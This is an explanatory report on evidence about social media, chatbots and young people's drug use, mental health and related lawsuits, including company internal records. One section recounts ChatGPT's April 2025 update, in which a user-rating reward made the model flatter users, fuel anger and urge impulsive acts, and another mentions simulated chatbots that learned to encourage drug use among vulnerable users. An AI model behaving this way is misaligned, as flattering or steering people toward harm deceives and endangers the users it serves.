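Social media could encourage drug use in at least four ways: posts that make it look normal, promotion by sellers, direct contact with dealers, and bad advice from chatbots. General measures of social media use cannot distinguish between these. HealthDay's *Problematic Screen Use in Early Adolescence Tied to Poor Mental Health* (2026) reports that among 8,119 ABCD participants, problematic use of phones and social media at age 11 or 12 preceded first use of alcohol, nicotine or other substances a year later. *Scrolling into substance use* examined how often American high school students use social media and whether they drink, vape or use cannabis. Neither study recorded which posts the teenagers saw, and teenagers who take risks may use both social media and drugs more.

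The largest review, *Social media use and health risk behaviours in young people* (Purba, Thomson and colleagues, 2023), covered 126 studies with about 1.4 million adolescents. The odds of drug use were 1.28 times as high among frequent users of social media as among infrequent ones (plausible range 1.05 to 1.56). If 10% of infrequent users took drugs, about 12.5% of frequent users would. The odds of drinking alcohol were 1.48 times as high among frequent users as among infrequent ones, and 2.43 times as high among teenagers who had seen posts featuring alcohol as among those who had not. The reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as low for alcohol and very low for drugs. Friends are an obvious confounder, because teenagers whose friends drink will see more posts about drinking and also be offered more drinks.

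Vassey, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *E-Cigarette and Cannabis Social Media Posts and Adolescent Substance Use*, dealt with some of these problems. They surveyed 4,232 pupils in the Los Angeles area who had never vaped nicotine or used cannabis, and surveyed them again a year later. They adjusted for the number of friends who vaped or used cannabis, anxiety, other tobacco use, family income and overall social media use. The table gives the odds of starting among pupils who saw e-cigarette or cannabis posts at least weekly, compared with the rest. Asterisks mark results that could be due to chance.

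| Posts seen at least weekly | Started vaping nicotine only | Started cannabis only | Started both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannabis posts, any platform | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Vaping posts on TikTok | 1.50* | 1.74 | 1.78 |
| Vaping posts on Instagram | 1.02* | 1.47* | 1.08* |
| Vaping posts on YouTube | 1.09* | 1.09* | 0.87* |

Only 166 of the pupils (3.9%) started using cannabis alone, so a ratio of 1.60 means roughly two extra starters for every 100 pupils who saw cannabis posts often. Imitation would be an odd explanation for the pattern, because cannabis posts predicted vaping nicotine, while vaping posts on TikTok predicted cannabis use but not vaping alone. People often vape cannabis too, which may blur the categories. But seeing these posts could also reflect a general curiosity about drugs, which the survey did not measure.

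Seeing posts may change beliefs before it changes behaviour. *Social media use, smoking expectancies, and nicotine experimentation in early adolescents* suggests that children who use social media more may form more positive beliefs about nicotine, which could lead some to try it. But a change in belief may not change behaviour. Facebook's arrival changed college students' beliefs about how much their peers drank, but Braghieri and colleagues found no direct effect on drinking or drug use.

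### Promotion by brands and influencers

Unlike friends, companies and paid influencers have a commercial interest in drug-related posts. For alcohol, Purba and colleagues could separate marketing from other users' posts. The odds of drinking were 3.21 times as high among teenagers who had seen other users' posts and 2.12 times as high among those who had seen marketing. The ranges around the two figures overlap, so other users' posts may not matter more than marketing. For vaping, *Exposure to e-cigarette content on social media* cites a cohort of more than 6,000 Americans aged 12 to 17 in which seeing advertising campaigns on social media made young people more willing to vape and less aware of the risks.

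In a second survey, of 3,380 pupils, Vassey and colleagues asked who had posted the content. Pupils who had seen vaping or cannabis posts by microinfluencers, people with roughly 10,000 to 100,000 followers, were more likely to have used cannabis in the past month. The same was true of pupils who had seen friends' cannabis posts. The survey took place at a single time, so pupils may have followed such accounts because they already used cannabis.

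The survey also could not establish which posts were paid promotion. Pupils most often said they did not know who was behind the vaping posts (18.1%), and fewer named brands (12.0%) or microinfluencers (5.8%). People cannot report promotion they do not recognise, so surveys will tend to underestimate promotion that is well disguised.

### Dealers and chatbots

Most of the figures on contact with dealers measure how common it is, not what it causes. In a 2019 survey of 2,006 people aged 16 to 24 by Volteface, a British drug-policy group, about a quarter said they saw illegal drugs advertised for sale on social media. Some who bought from these sellers would otherwise have bought on the street, so the platform changed only their supplier.

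Counting users may also miss the main danger. In 2022 Joseph Friedman and colleagues reported that overdose deaths among American adolescents had nearly doubled, from 492 in 2019 to 954 in 2020, although surveys showed no matching rise in drug use. They pointed to the spread of fentanyl, a very strong opioid, in counterfeit pills. A platform that connects a teenager with a seller of such pills could contribute to a death without adding anyone to the statistics on regular use. The figures do not show where the victims got their drugs, so the claim that social media played a part rests mostly on individual cases, some of which have led to lawsuits.

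The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT in 2025 with questions about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, and judged 53% of 1,200 replies harmful. This audit and the simulations in which chatbots learned to encourage drug use show what chatbots can say, but not what people do afterwards. The surveys of pupils in Los Angeles mostly predate the wide use of chatbots and did not ask about them. To measure any effect on drug use, a cohort study would have to record who asks chatbots about drugs, what they already take and what the chatbots reply, because people who ask about doses have often already decided to use a drug.

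### Exposure and ranking

None of these studies separates the effect of engagement-based ranking from the effect of exposure. They measure hours of use, loss of control or remembered posts, and a teenager who remembers seeing cannabis posts on TikTok may have searched for them, followed a friend who shared them or been shown them by the recommender. Differences in ranking might explain why the results for TikTok and Instagram differ, but so might differences in the platforms' users and videos.

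Ranking makes the direction of causation harder to establish. If a teenager lingers over cannabis videos, a recommender will show more of them, so interest in a drug is a cause of exposure as well as a result of it. Separating the two effects would take an experiment that removed recommended drug posts from a random selection of feeds, left searches and friends' posts alone, and tracked drug use for a year or more.

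### AI companions and loneliness

In November 2026 the pollster Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital published a survey of 15,925 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports that 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Those who used it as a friend were lonelier. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so some young people with friends also use AI as a companion.

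The survey questioned everyone only once, so, as Gallup's researchers stress, it cannot show whether lonely people turn to AI, AI makes people lonelier, or something else causes both. A trial offers some evidence on the direction, but for a different kind of use, because most participants used AI mainly to get work done. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became slightly less lonely than those who gave them up for a day.

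In 14 of the 16 countries, Gallup used online samples that were not random, according to *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026). People who answer online surveys probably use AI more than those who don't, so the 33% may be too high for young people in general. A fund set up by Pinterest, a social media company, supported the work.

Family circumstances predicted well-being more strongly than online habits did in the survey. Young people with comfortable family finances, a safe home and a good relationship with a parent or carer rated their lives 3.4 points higher on a 10-point scale than those with none of these. Scrolling through short videos was the only online activity associated with lower ratings after adjustment, and watching longer videos was not. Critics of endless feeds would predict this difference. But six in ten respondents said they often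 or always scroll when they feel lonely, so unhappiness may lead to scrolling.

### Who is most affected

Existing vulnerability seems to matter, since the effects in the Facebook study were largest among students whose sex, age and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness. After Facebook arrived, more of these students were diagnosed with depression, had therapy for it or took antidepressants, so the harm went beyond slightly worse answers on a questionnaire.

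Estimates were largest at ages 12 to 13 in Australia, while in the United States a cycle of problematic use and depression appeared in the middle teens. Girls stand out in much of this research, partly because more of them are depressed to begin with. In the Australian cohort, heavy use was associated with 6.7 more cases of high depressive symptoms per 100 girls (a relative increase of 22%) and 5.8 more per 100 boys (49%). Boys may also react in ways that studies of depression miss. HealthDay's *Problematic Social Media Use Linked to Worsening of ADHD Symptoms* (2026) reports that in the ABCD cohort, years of unusually high problematic use preceded worse attention and hyperactivity symptoms, particularly in boys.

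Losing control over use is a better warning sign than hours of use, at least for suicidal behaviour. However, nearly a third of the children in that analysis had rising addictive use of social media or phones, and the great majority of them reported no suicidal behaviour. The measure identifies a group at higher risk but cannot predict which few children in it will come to serious harm.

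## What companies' internal records show

Companies rarely publish what they learn from experiments on their own users. Most of what the public knows comes from thousands of pages that former Facebook employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021, documents that lawyers obtained for lawsuits, and a few explanations that companies volunteered. This evidence is selective, because leakers and lawyers choose documents that support an accusation and companies choose what to admit. An alarming email proves that one employee held a view, but not that the employee was right or that the company acted on it.

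### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour posts that would get friends and family talking. Mosseri (2018), in *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, presented this as a move away from "consuming media in isolation". Mark Zuckerberg said research had linked passive viewing to lower well-being, and told users to expect time spent on Facebook to fall.

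In internal memos, Facebook staff gave a second reason for changing how posts were scored, according to *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021). Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and staff feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. The company began scoring posts by the interactions they produced. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment or message earned 30, so ten long comments in a quarrel counted as much as 300 likes.

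Fortune's *People Spend Less Time on Facebook After News Feed Changes* (2018) reported that early changes to the feed cut time spent on Facebook by roughly 5%. But in tests that August, the new ranking helped the business by slowing the fall in comments and mostly increasing the number of people using Facebook each day.

The feed also became angrier, according to Facebook's data scientists. Publishers and political parties had learned that outrage drew comments. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the new ranking had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%. Parties have an obvious motive to blame an algorithm for their own hostility, and the memos cannot show how much of the hostility the ranking caused. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed. It is harder to dismiss Facebook's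 surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many users said their feeds had got worse.

Facebook's staff proposed several remedies, one of which was to stop boosting posts that the software expected people to share or comment on as they passed down long chains of users. Facebook did this for political and health posts in spring 2020, after tests showed that it reduced false content. Anna Stepanov, who led the team, asked Zuckerberg to extend the change. She wrote that he was open to testing it but would not launch it if there was "a material tradeoff" with the interaction metric. Her account is the clearest record of an engagement target taking priority over a proposed safeguard, though it is one participant's summary of a meeting. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, said people exploit any optimisation in some way and that the company had a team to limit this. In August 2021 Facebook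 announced it was expanding tests that put less weight on predicted comments and shares for political posts.

### The weight on angry reactions

In *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, Merrill and Oremus (2021) traced how Facebook weighted the emoji that users can click instead of a like.

| Period | Like | Angry | Love |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| From 2018 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, first cut | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
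| From September 2020 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Engineers reasoned that a reaction took more effort than a like and signalled a stronger impression. In 2019 the company's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, abuse and low-quality news. Staff proposed giving angry reactions less weight twice that year, but both proposals failed. There was some reason to hesitate, because posts that make people angry might, as one employee pointed out, be essential to protests against corrupt regimes.

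Reason, a libertarian magazine, objected that the story left out love, which had the same weight as anger and which people clicked about 25 times as often. The objection is fair about the totals. In one week, users clicked love 11 billion times and angry 429 million times. At five points a reaction, love would have contributed 55 billion points and anger about 2 billion. But the ranking scored posts individually, and the angry clicks were concentrated on the worst ones, so they could still push those posts to the top despite being a small share of all points.

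After Facebook cut the weight to zero, its data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence, while their activity on the site did not change. In the later trial on X, moving hostile posts down the feed also had no measurable effect on use. Since removing the weight did not reduce activity, inertia may explain at least as well as greed why Facebook had kept it for three years.

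### Instagram's research on teenagers

Instagram's researchers wrote on a 2019 slide, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) made this the best-known sentence of the leak. Raychoudhury (2021) replied for the company in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that the figure applied only to girls who had already reported body image problems. On each of the other 11 issues in the survey, more of the girls who had the issue said Instagram helped than said it hurt.

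| Problem the girls reported | Instagram made it better | No impact | Instagram made it worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sadness | 57% | 34% | 9% |
| Loneliness | 51% | 36% | 13% |
| Anxiety | 40% | 48% | 12% |
| Body image | 22% | 45.5% | about 32% |

The samples were also small. Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1* states that fewer than 150 girls in six countries answered the questions about body image, so "one in three" means fewer than 50 girls. It adds that the sample was unrepresentative and that the survey recorded opinions about Instagram's effect, not the effect itself. These points are correct, but they apply equally to the reassuring rows of the table, since a girl who feels less lonely on Instagram may not know how lonely she would be without it.

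Meta, Facebook's parent company, also had larger surveys. In one survey of more than 50,000 users, 34% of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram. The figure comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that school districts suing several platforms filed in federal court. The survey is too large for the complaint about small samples to apply, but it does not show how much pressure the same girls would have felt elsewhere.

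The company tested one plausible remedy. Teenagers in focus groups had said that counts of likes made them anxious, so Instagram hid the counts in a trial called Project Daisy. Overall well-being did not change. Executives then argued that launching the feature would make the company look caring, and in May 2021 it became an option for all users, according to Wells and colleagues. Adam Mosseri, by then the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that hiding the counts had not changed much about how people felt.

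During the 2023–24 school year, Meta surveyed more than 1,000 teenagers and sampled what Instagram showed them over three months. PhoneArena's *Particular Instagram users might be at risk because of personalized experiences* reports that those who felt bad about their bodies saw more posts about body image and risky behaviour. As with cannabis videos, the recommender may have been responding to an interest they already had.

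### Counts of compulsive users

Meta has tried to count the people who cannot control their use of Facebook. One early survey put 3.1% of American users in a "severe" group and another 55% in a "mild" one. Meta published the 3.1% as an upper bound and left out the mild group. In 2019 its researchers revised the questions to follow the format of mental health questionnaires, surveyed 42,000 people in several countries and arrived at 12.5%. The fourfold difference comes largely from where the researchers drew the line, so neither figure is an objective count. Zuckerberg conceded in testimony that even 3% of billions of users "is a lot of people".

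Lawyers' choice of figures also matters. The school districts' brief cites Instagram data in which 43.3% of teenagers opened the app between midnight and 4 a.m. at least once a week. In the same data, 4.1% spent 18 minutes or more on it during those hours. The smaller figure is probably closer to the share who lost much sleep.

*Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, quotes a Meta employee's message that "IG is a drug". It also quotes a senior data scientist who wrote that some users were clearly addicted and worried that rewarding repeated visits encouraged Meta to make its products more addictive. Meta replied that no diagnostic manual recognises social media addiction, and that some employees' beliefs do not establish what its executives knew. The judge found enough evidence for a trial but did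 not decide who was right.

Faulty redactions in a lawsuit by Kentucky exposed some of TikTok's internal records. The company had identified a "habit moment", which users reach by watching 260 videos in their first week, according to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*. OPB's *States probed TikTok for years* (2024) reports that Kentucky's investigators inferred from TikTok's figure that an average user could become addicted in under 35 minutes.

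Watching 260 videos takes just under 35 minutes if each lasts eight seconds, as they assume, but more than two hours if each lasts 30 seconds. The threshold also may not mark the point at which a habit forms. People who enjoy TikTok watch more videos in the first week and are also more likely to stay, so the count could predict retention without causing it.

The Nebraska Attorney General's Office quotes statements in internal TikTok documents that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that young users have little ability to regulate their own use. According to the documents, infinite scroll, autoplay and constant notifications limit users' control. TikTok's own research found that compulsive use correlated with a range of mental health problems. The company said the Kentucky complaint took outdated documents out of context, and pointed to safeguards such as default screen-time limits.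 According to the complaint, TikTok's tests found that its time-limit tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

Less has emerged about YouTube. Press accounts of the school districts' case quote an internal document in which staff found that driving more frequent daily use fitted poorly with efforts to improve users' digital well-being. The quoted finding does not include a count of compulsive users. Google, which owns YouTube, replied that YouTube is a streaming service that people watch mainly on television screens and "not a social network", Legal Reader reports. The reply addresses the comparison with Facebook but not the conflict that staff described.

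### The deactivation study that Meta stopped

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, with the survey company Nielsen. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. In pilot tests, people who left Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project and attributed the results to the "existing media narrative" about the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025).

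Meta says it stopped the study because its methods were flawed, according to HackerNoon's *Meta Accused of Burying Research That Linked Facebook Usage to Teen Depression*. The concern was reasonable, because participants' expectations may also have inflated the results of the small academic trials described earlier. But Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global affairs, asked colleagues whether perception could really explain the whole effect, and another employee insisted that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. A better-designed trial could have tested this, but Meta ended the project and left the question open. One employee warned that leaving bad results unpublished might remind people of tobacco companies.

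Meta suppressed one causal result but allowed another to be published, so the charge that it buried causal evidence needs qualifying. In autumn 2020 it also ran the much larger deactivation study described earlier, which likewise found that people felt better after leaving Facebook, although that study was not published until 2025.

The school districts' brief also accuses Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 senators asked Meta if it could determine whether heavier use by teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or anxiety, and it answered no. The pilot is weak evidence against that answer because the question was about teenage girls. Meta's earlier teen research is more relevant, since young people had told the company that Instagram made them anxious and depressed. However, those were opinions, and Meta could reasonably say that they did not establish a correlation.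 Its narrow answer was defensible, but it did not tell senators what the researchers had found.

### Google's search revenue targets

Google's emails became public through the US government's antitrust case over its search business. In February 2019, search advertising was falling short of its revenue target, and Google declared a "code yellow", its term for an urgent problem that takes staff off other work. The advertising side wanted more search queries.

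Ben Gomes, who then ran Google's search, complained that the team was "getting too close to the money". He also explained that the number of queries is a bad target because Google could raise it quickly by switching off spelling correction or undoing ranking improvements, so that people had to search again. In May Jerry Dischler, an advertising executive, asked colleagues how badly they wanted to hit that quarter's numbers, and warned that a lower share price would hurt morale.

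The emails are good evidence of pressure, but they do not show that Google made search worse, since Gomes listed those changes as examples of what to avoid. Ed Zitron, a technology writer, argued in a widely read 2024 essay that a ranking update in March 2019 had sacrificed quality for revenue. He based this mainly on the update's timing. Google called the claim "baseless speculation", said the update was meant to improve results, and repeated that its advertising systems do not affect unpaid results.

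The stronger evidence about Google's incentives is an internal experiment from 2020. Judge Amit Mehta, who ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly, cited the experiment as showing that Google would not lose search revenue even if it made its results significantly worse. This fits the case of locked-in users in the economic models. Google responded to the ruling by stressing that the judge had also recognised its search engine as the best available.

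### The flattering version of ChatGPT

OpenAI published its own account of a failure in OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, such as whether its replies are correct, safe and liked by users. In April 2025 the process went wrong as follows:

1. OpenAI prepared an update to GPT-4o, then the main ChatGPT model. It added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.
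2. The update did well on automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. No test before launch measured sycophancy.
3. Some of the expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went by the numbers and released the update on 24 and 25 April.
4. ChatGPT began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them towards impulsive acts.
5. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night, 27 April. The next day it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

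OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings probably made this worse because people sometimes favour agreeable replies. It called this an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes. Still, the sequence closely resembles Williams and colleagues' simulations, including the reassuring test scores. But people noticed the problem within days because GPT-4o flattered everyone, whereas the most worrying chatbot in the simulations flattered only a vulnerable minority. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a version that misled a small fraction of them might have stayed in use for much longer.

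OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each launch, to let problems with a model's personality block a release, and to give more weight to testers' impressions when they conflict with the metrics. It also admitted it had not realised how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

### OpenAI's usage targets and attachment estimate

In its account, OpenAI says its trials with users track "usage patterns" but gives no figures. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that the flattering version had won its trial partly because users were more likely to come back to it each day. It also reported that in October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff the company faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

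OpenAI had said in August 2025 that it did not judge ChatGPT by time spent or clicks, but did track whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product was useful. A target for daily users is consistent with that statement, but it is also a target for engagement. The April update showed that return visits can rise because a chatbot flatters people.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or 1.2 million of roughly 800 million people, showed potentially heightened emotional attachment to it. OpenAI looked for signs that people relied on the chatbot at the expense of relationships, obligations or well-being, and found them in about 0.03% of messages. It warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in method could change the figures a lot. The estimate covers a single week, and the number of people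 affected at some point in a year could be much higher. It also does not measure how many of them were lonely before they started using ChatGPT.

### Company experiments on long-term retention

Engagement and welfare do not always conflict. Several companies have found in their own experiments that they could treat users better without giving up revenue. In 2015 Henning Hohnhold, Deirdre O'Brien and Diane Tang of Google described a way to measure the lasting effect of advertisements on search users. They showed some people more or worse advertisements for a period, then showed everyone the same ones and compared how often each group clicked. People who had seen bad advertisements had learned to ignore good ones too. Using this method, Google halved the number of advertisements on mobile searches, and estimated that it would gain revenue in the long run because users would give more attention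 to the rest.

Meta's data scientists reported a similar result for notifications in 2022. When Facebook sent a group of users only the few notifications most relevant to them, visits fell at first, so a two-week test would have led the company to reject the change. Over about a year, however, the loss became a gain.

Instagram also had evidence that compulsive use leads people to delete the app. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Instagram's researchers reported in a 2023 presentation that 56% of the teenagers surveyed found it hard to manage their time on social media, and that those whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete Instagram. This is a correlation, and people who delete an app often reinstall it. But the finding gives Meta a commercial reason to help these users, which is missing from the models based only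 on session length.

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts were good or bad for the world, and found that users were more likely to consider widely seen posts bad. Engineers trained software to predict which posts users would consider bad and move them down the feed. According to the *New York Times*, people then saw fewer of these posts but opened Facebook less often. The team then tested a weaker version that let more of the posts through and did not reduce visits, and Facebook adopted it.

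## Individual cases and court verdicts

The evidence in a lawsuit can include years of one person's messages, medical notes and testimony. This can establish that a harm happened and how events unfolded, but it cannot show how common the harm is, and it is weak evidence of what would have happened otherwise.

Lawsuits over individual suicides can't show whether a chatbot causes more deaths than it prevents. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, and 10 in every 100,000 people die by suicide in an ordinary year. About 10,000 of its users would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect, and some of them would have told it about their plans. If the chatbot also caused 100 deaths and prevented 1,000, some of the deaths it caused might lead to lawsuits, but the ones it prevented would not.

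A complaint contains allegations that the plaintiff has yet to prove. A settlement ends a case without deciding who was right. A verdict for the plaintiff in a civil trial generally means the jurors found the claim more likely true than not on the evidence they heard. It is not a scientific finding about users in general.

### The Los Angeles trial

In early 2026 a Los Angeles jury heard the case of a 20-year-old woman, identified in court papers as K.G.M., who had sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Her case was a bellwether, a test of how thousands of similar claims might fare. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial.

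K.G.M. testified that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and was on social media "all day long" as a child, according to Huamani and Ortutay's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026). When asked why she had stayed, she said "it's too hard to be without it", according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies*. Her lawyers argued that endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her and made her mental health worse.

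Meta blamed K.G.M.'s problems on her turbulent home life and said none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Its lawyer showed the jury medical records in which she described verbal abuse by her parents, according to Egypt Independent. The lawyer also stressed that researchers disagree about social media addiction, according to Fortune's *Google lawyer on YouTube* (2026). YouTube compared itself to television and said K.G.M. had averaged about one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of short videos. Both companies pointed to tools that let users control their use.

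On 25 March, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found Meta and YouTube negligent. Nine of the 12 jurors had to agree on each claim, and two consistently dissented. The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages, after finding that the companies had acted with malice, oppression or fraud. It held Meta 70% responsible, so Meta's share is $4.2 million and YouTube's is $1.8 million. These sums are small for either company, but a thousand similar awards would total $6 billion.

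Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026) for YouTube asked whether the company knew, or should "reasonably have known", of a likely danger to minors. A yes to that question does not establish actual knowledge, although news reports often said the jury had found that the companies knew their products were dangerous. The finding of malice, oppression or fraud does suggest that the jurors thought the companies had been worse than careless.

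The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in June, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Meta appealed in July, as reported in ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026), and YouTube appealed within days.

### The legal test of causation

The jurors had to decide whether each company's negligence was a "substantial factor" in causing K.G.M.'s harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that is more than remote or trivial. Social media did not have to be the only cause of her problems, or even the main one, so a juror could believe everything Meta said about her childhood and still find the company liable.

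In the Melbourne cohort described earlier, heavy social media use was associated with 22% more cases of high depressive symptoms among girls. If heavy use caused the whole difference, it would add 22 cases to every 100 that would have occurred anyway, and so account for 22 of every 122 cases among heavy users, or 18%. This figure alone could not show that a particular girl would probably have been well without social media. Her lawyers would need evidence about her, such as when her symptoms began and whether they eased when she stopped using it.

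The 18% also leaves out girls who would have been depressed anyway but whose depression social media made worse. K.G.M. claimed this kind of harm, and the substantial-factor test allows for it. The verdict is therefore compatible with the small average effects found in population studies.

### Section 230 and claims about design

Plaintiffs sue over design largely because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, protects online services from liability for what their users post. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court let parents sue over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed, after their sons died in a high-speed car crash. Section 230 did not bar the claim because Snap had built the filter itself and the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

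Judges disagree about how far this reasoning extends. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the judge in charge of the federal social media cases, considered the platforms' features one by one. She allowed claims over poor parental controls, missing tools for limiting one's own time and obstacles to deleting an account, but held that Section 230 barred product claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive use. In the California state cases, Judge Carolyn Kuhl allowed a broader negligence claim, so the jury in K.G.M.'s case heard about endless feeds. The jurors were instructed to ignore the content of the posts and videos K.G.M. saw.

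Ignoring content is difficult in practice. K.G.M. also alleged that she had experienced bullying and sextortion (threats to share explicit images) on Instagram, and she testified that social media had affected how she saw herself. A feed's design cannot hold anyone's attention without content, so the harm it does depends partly on what the feed shows. The distinction between design and content is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, because a company can add a stopping point to a feed without removing any posts, but it is much less convincing as an explanation of what made someone ill.

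Federal appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 protects platforms' recommendations. In 2024 one court held that TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous challenge to a 10-year-old girl, who died attempting it, was the company's own speech and so fell outside Section 230. In 2025 another held that Section 230 protected Facebook from a suit over its ranking algorithm, brought by the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting.

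Companies also invoke the First Amendment, which protects free speech. This defence can conflict with the one based on Section 230, because if a ranking is the company's own expression, the First Amendment might protect it but Section 230 may not.

### New Mexico's case against Meta

New Mexico accused Meta of misleading the public about children's safety on its platforms. *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's consumer protection law and imposed $375 million in penalties. That is $5,000 per violation, the maximum under the law, so the total reflects how the jury counted violations and does not measure how much any child suffered.

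Judge Bryan Biedscheid then heard a separate claim that Meta had created a public nuisance, a legal term for a harm to the community such as pollution. In August he concluded that Meta was "a cause of" the nuisance and had substantially contributed to it, according to MLex's *Meta ordered to pay $567 million to fund mental health remedies* (2026). He ordered the company to pay $567 million into a fund for screening, treatment and education. IAPP's *A view from DC* compares the payment to one for an environmental clean-up rather than a fine for past misconduct.

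Biedscheid also ordered warnings, restrictions on AI chatbots and a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18, according to PBS's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. He refused the state's request to redesign the recommendation algorithms, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. The order set no deadline for the new safeguards, and Meta said it would appeal.

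In October another New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a case about misleading Facebook users on privacy, misinformation and hate speech (Hendricks, 2026, *'No corporation is too powerful'*). The ruling is therefore not evidence about mental health.

### The settlement with the states

The trial in a case brought by California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey opened in Oakland on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, Meta settled with a coalition of 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to $17.1 billion. Texas announced its own settlement of more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Judge Gonzalez Rogers signed the main agreement the same day, making its terms enforceable in court, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram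 after two hours a day*.

About $12 billion of Meta's $17 billion settlement is guaranteed. The rest depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap become bound by similar rules (Bansal and Hendrix, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, 2026). If they do, the restrictions on teenagers' use would also tighten (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta*, 2026).

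| Default for users under 18 | Now agreed | If rivals accept similar terms |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit on Facebook and Instagram combined | 2 hours | 1 hour |
| Night-time block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |

Only a parent can lift these two restrictions. Meta must also hide like counts from teenagers, silence notifications at night and during the school day, and offer a non-personalised feed. An independent auditor will check compliance, but the states must apparently keep the audit reports confidential, which would deprive researchers of useful data.

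The settlement includes measures that the states might not have won at trial. In 2023 Gonzalez Rogers held that Section 230 barred product claims over the lack of default time limits and night-time blocks, but Meta has now agreed to both. The settlement still allows infinite scroll, and personalised ranking for teenagers who do not switch it off.

Evidence on the agreed measures is mixed. Hiding like counts did not change overall well-being in Instagram's own trial. A limit that only a parent can lift may work better than the voluntary ones that most participants in the Canadian experiments failed to keep. Teenagers may also switch to another app. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) uses this argument to urge TikTok and YouTube to adopt the same rules, which would also remove a competitive disadvantage for Meta. The 2020 deactivation study gives the argument some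 support, since people who left Instagram spent all the time this freed up on other apps.

### Suits by individuals and school districts

The settlement with the states did not end the claims by individuals and school districts. In May 2026, before the Oakland trial, Meta had settled with a Kentucky school district that wanted the platforms to cover its spending on pupils' mental health. YouTube, Snap and TikTok had already settled with the district, according to Reuters' *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026).

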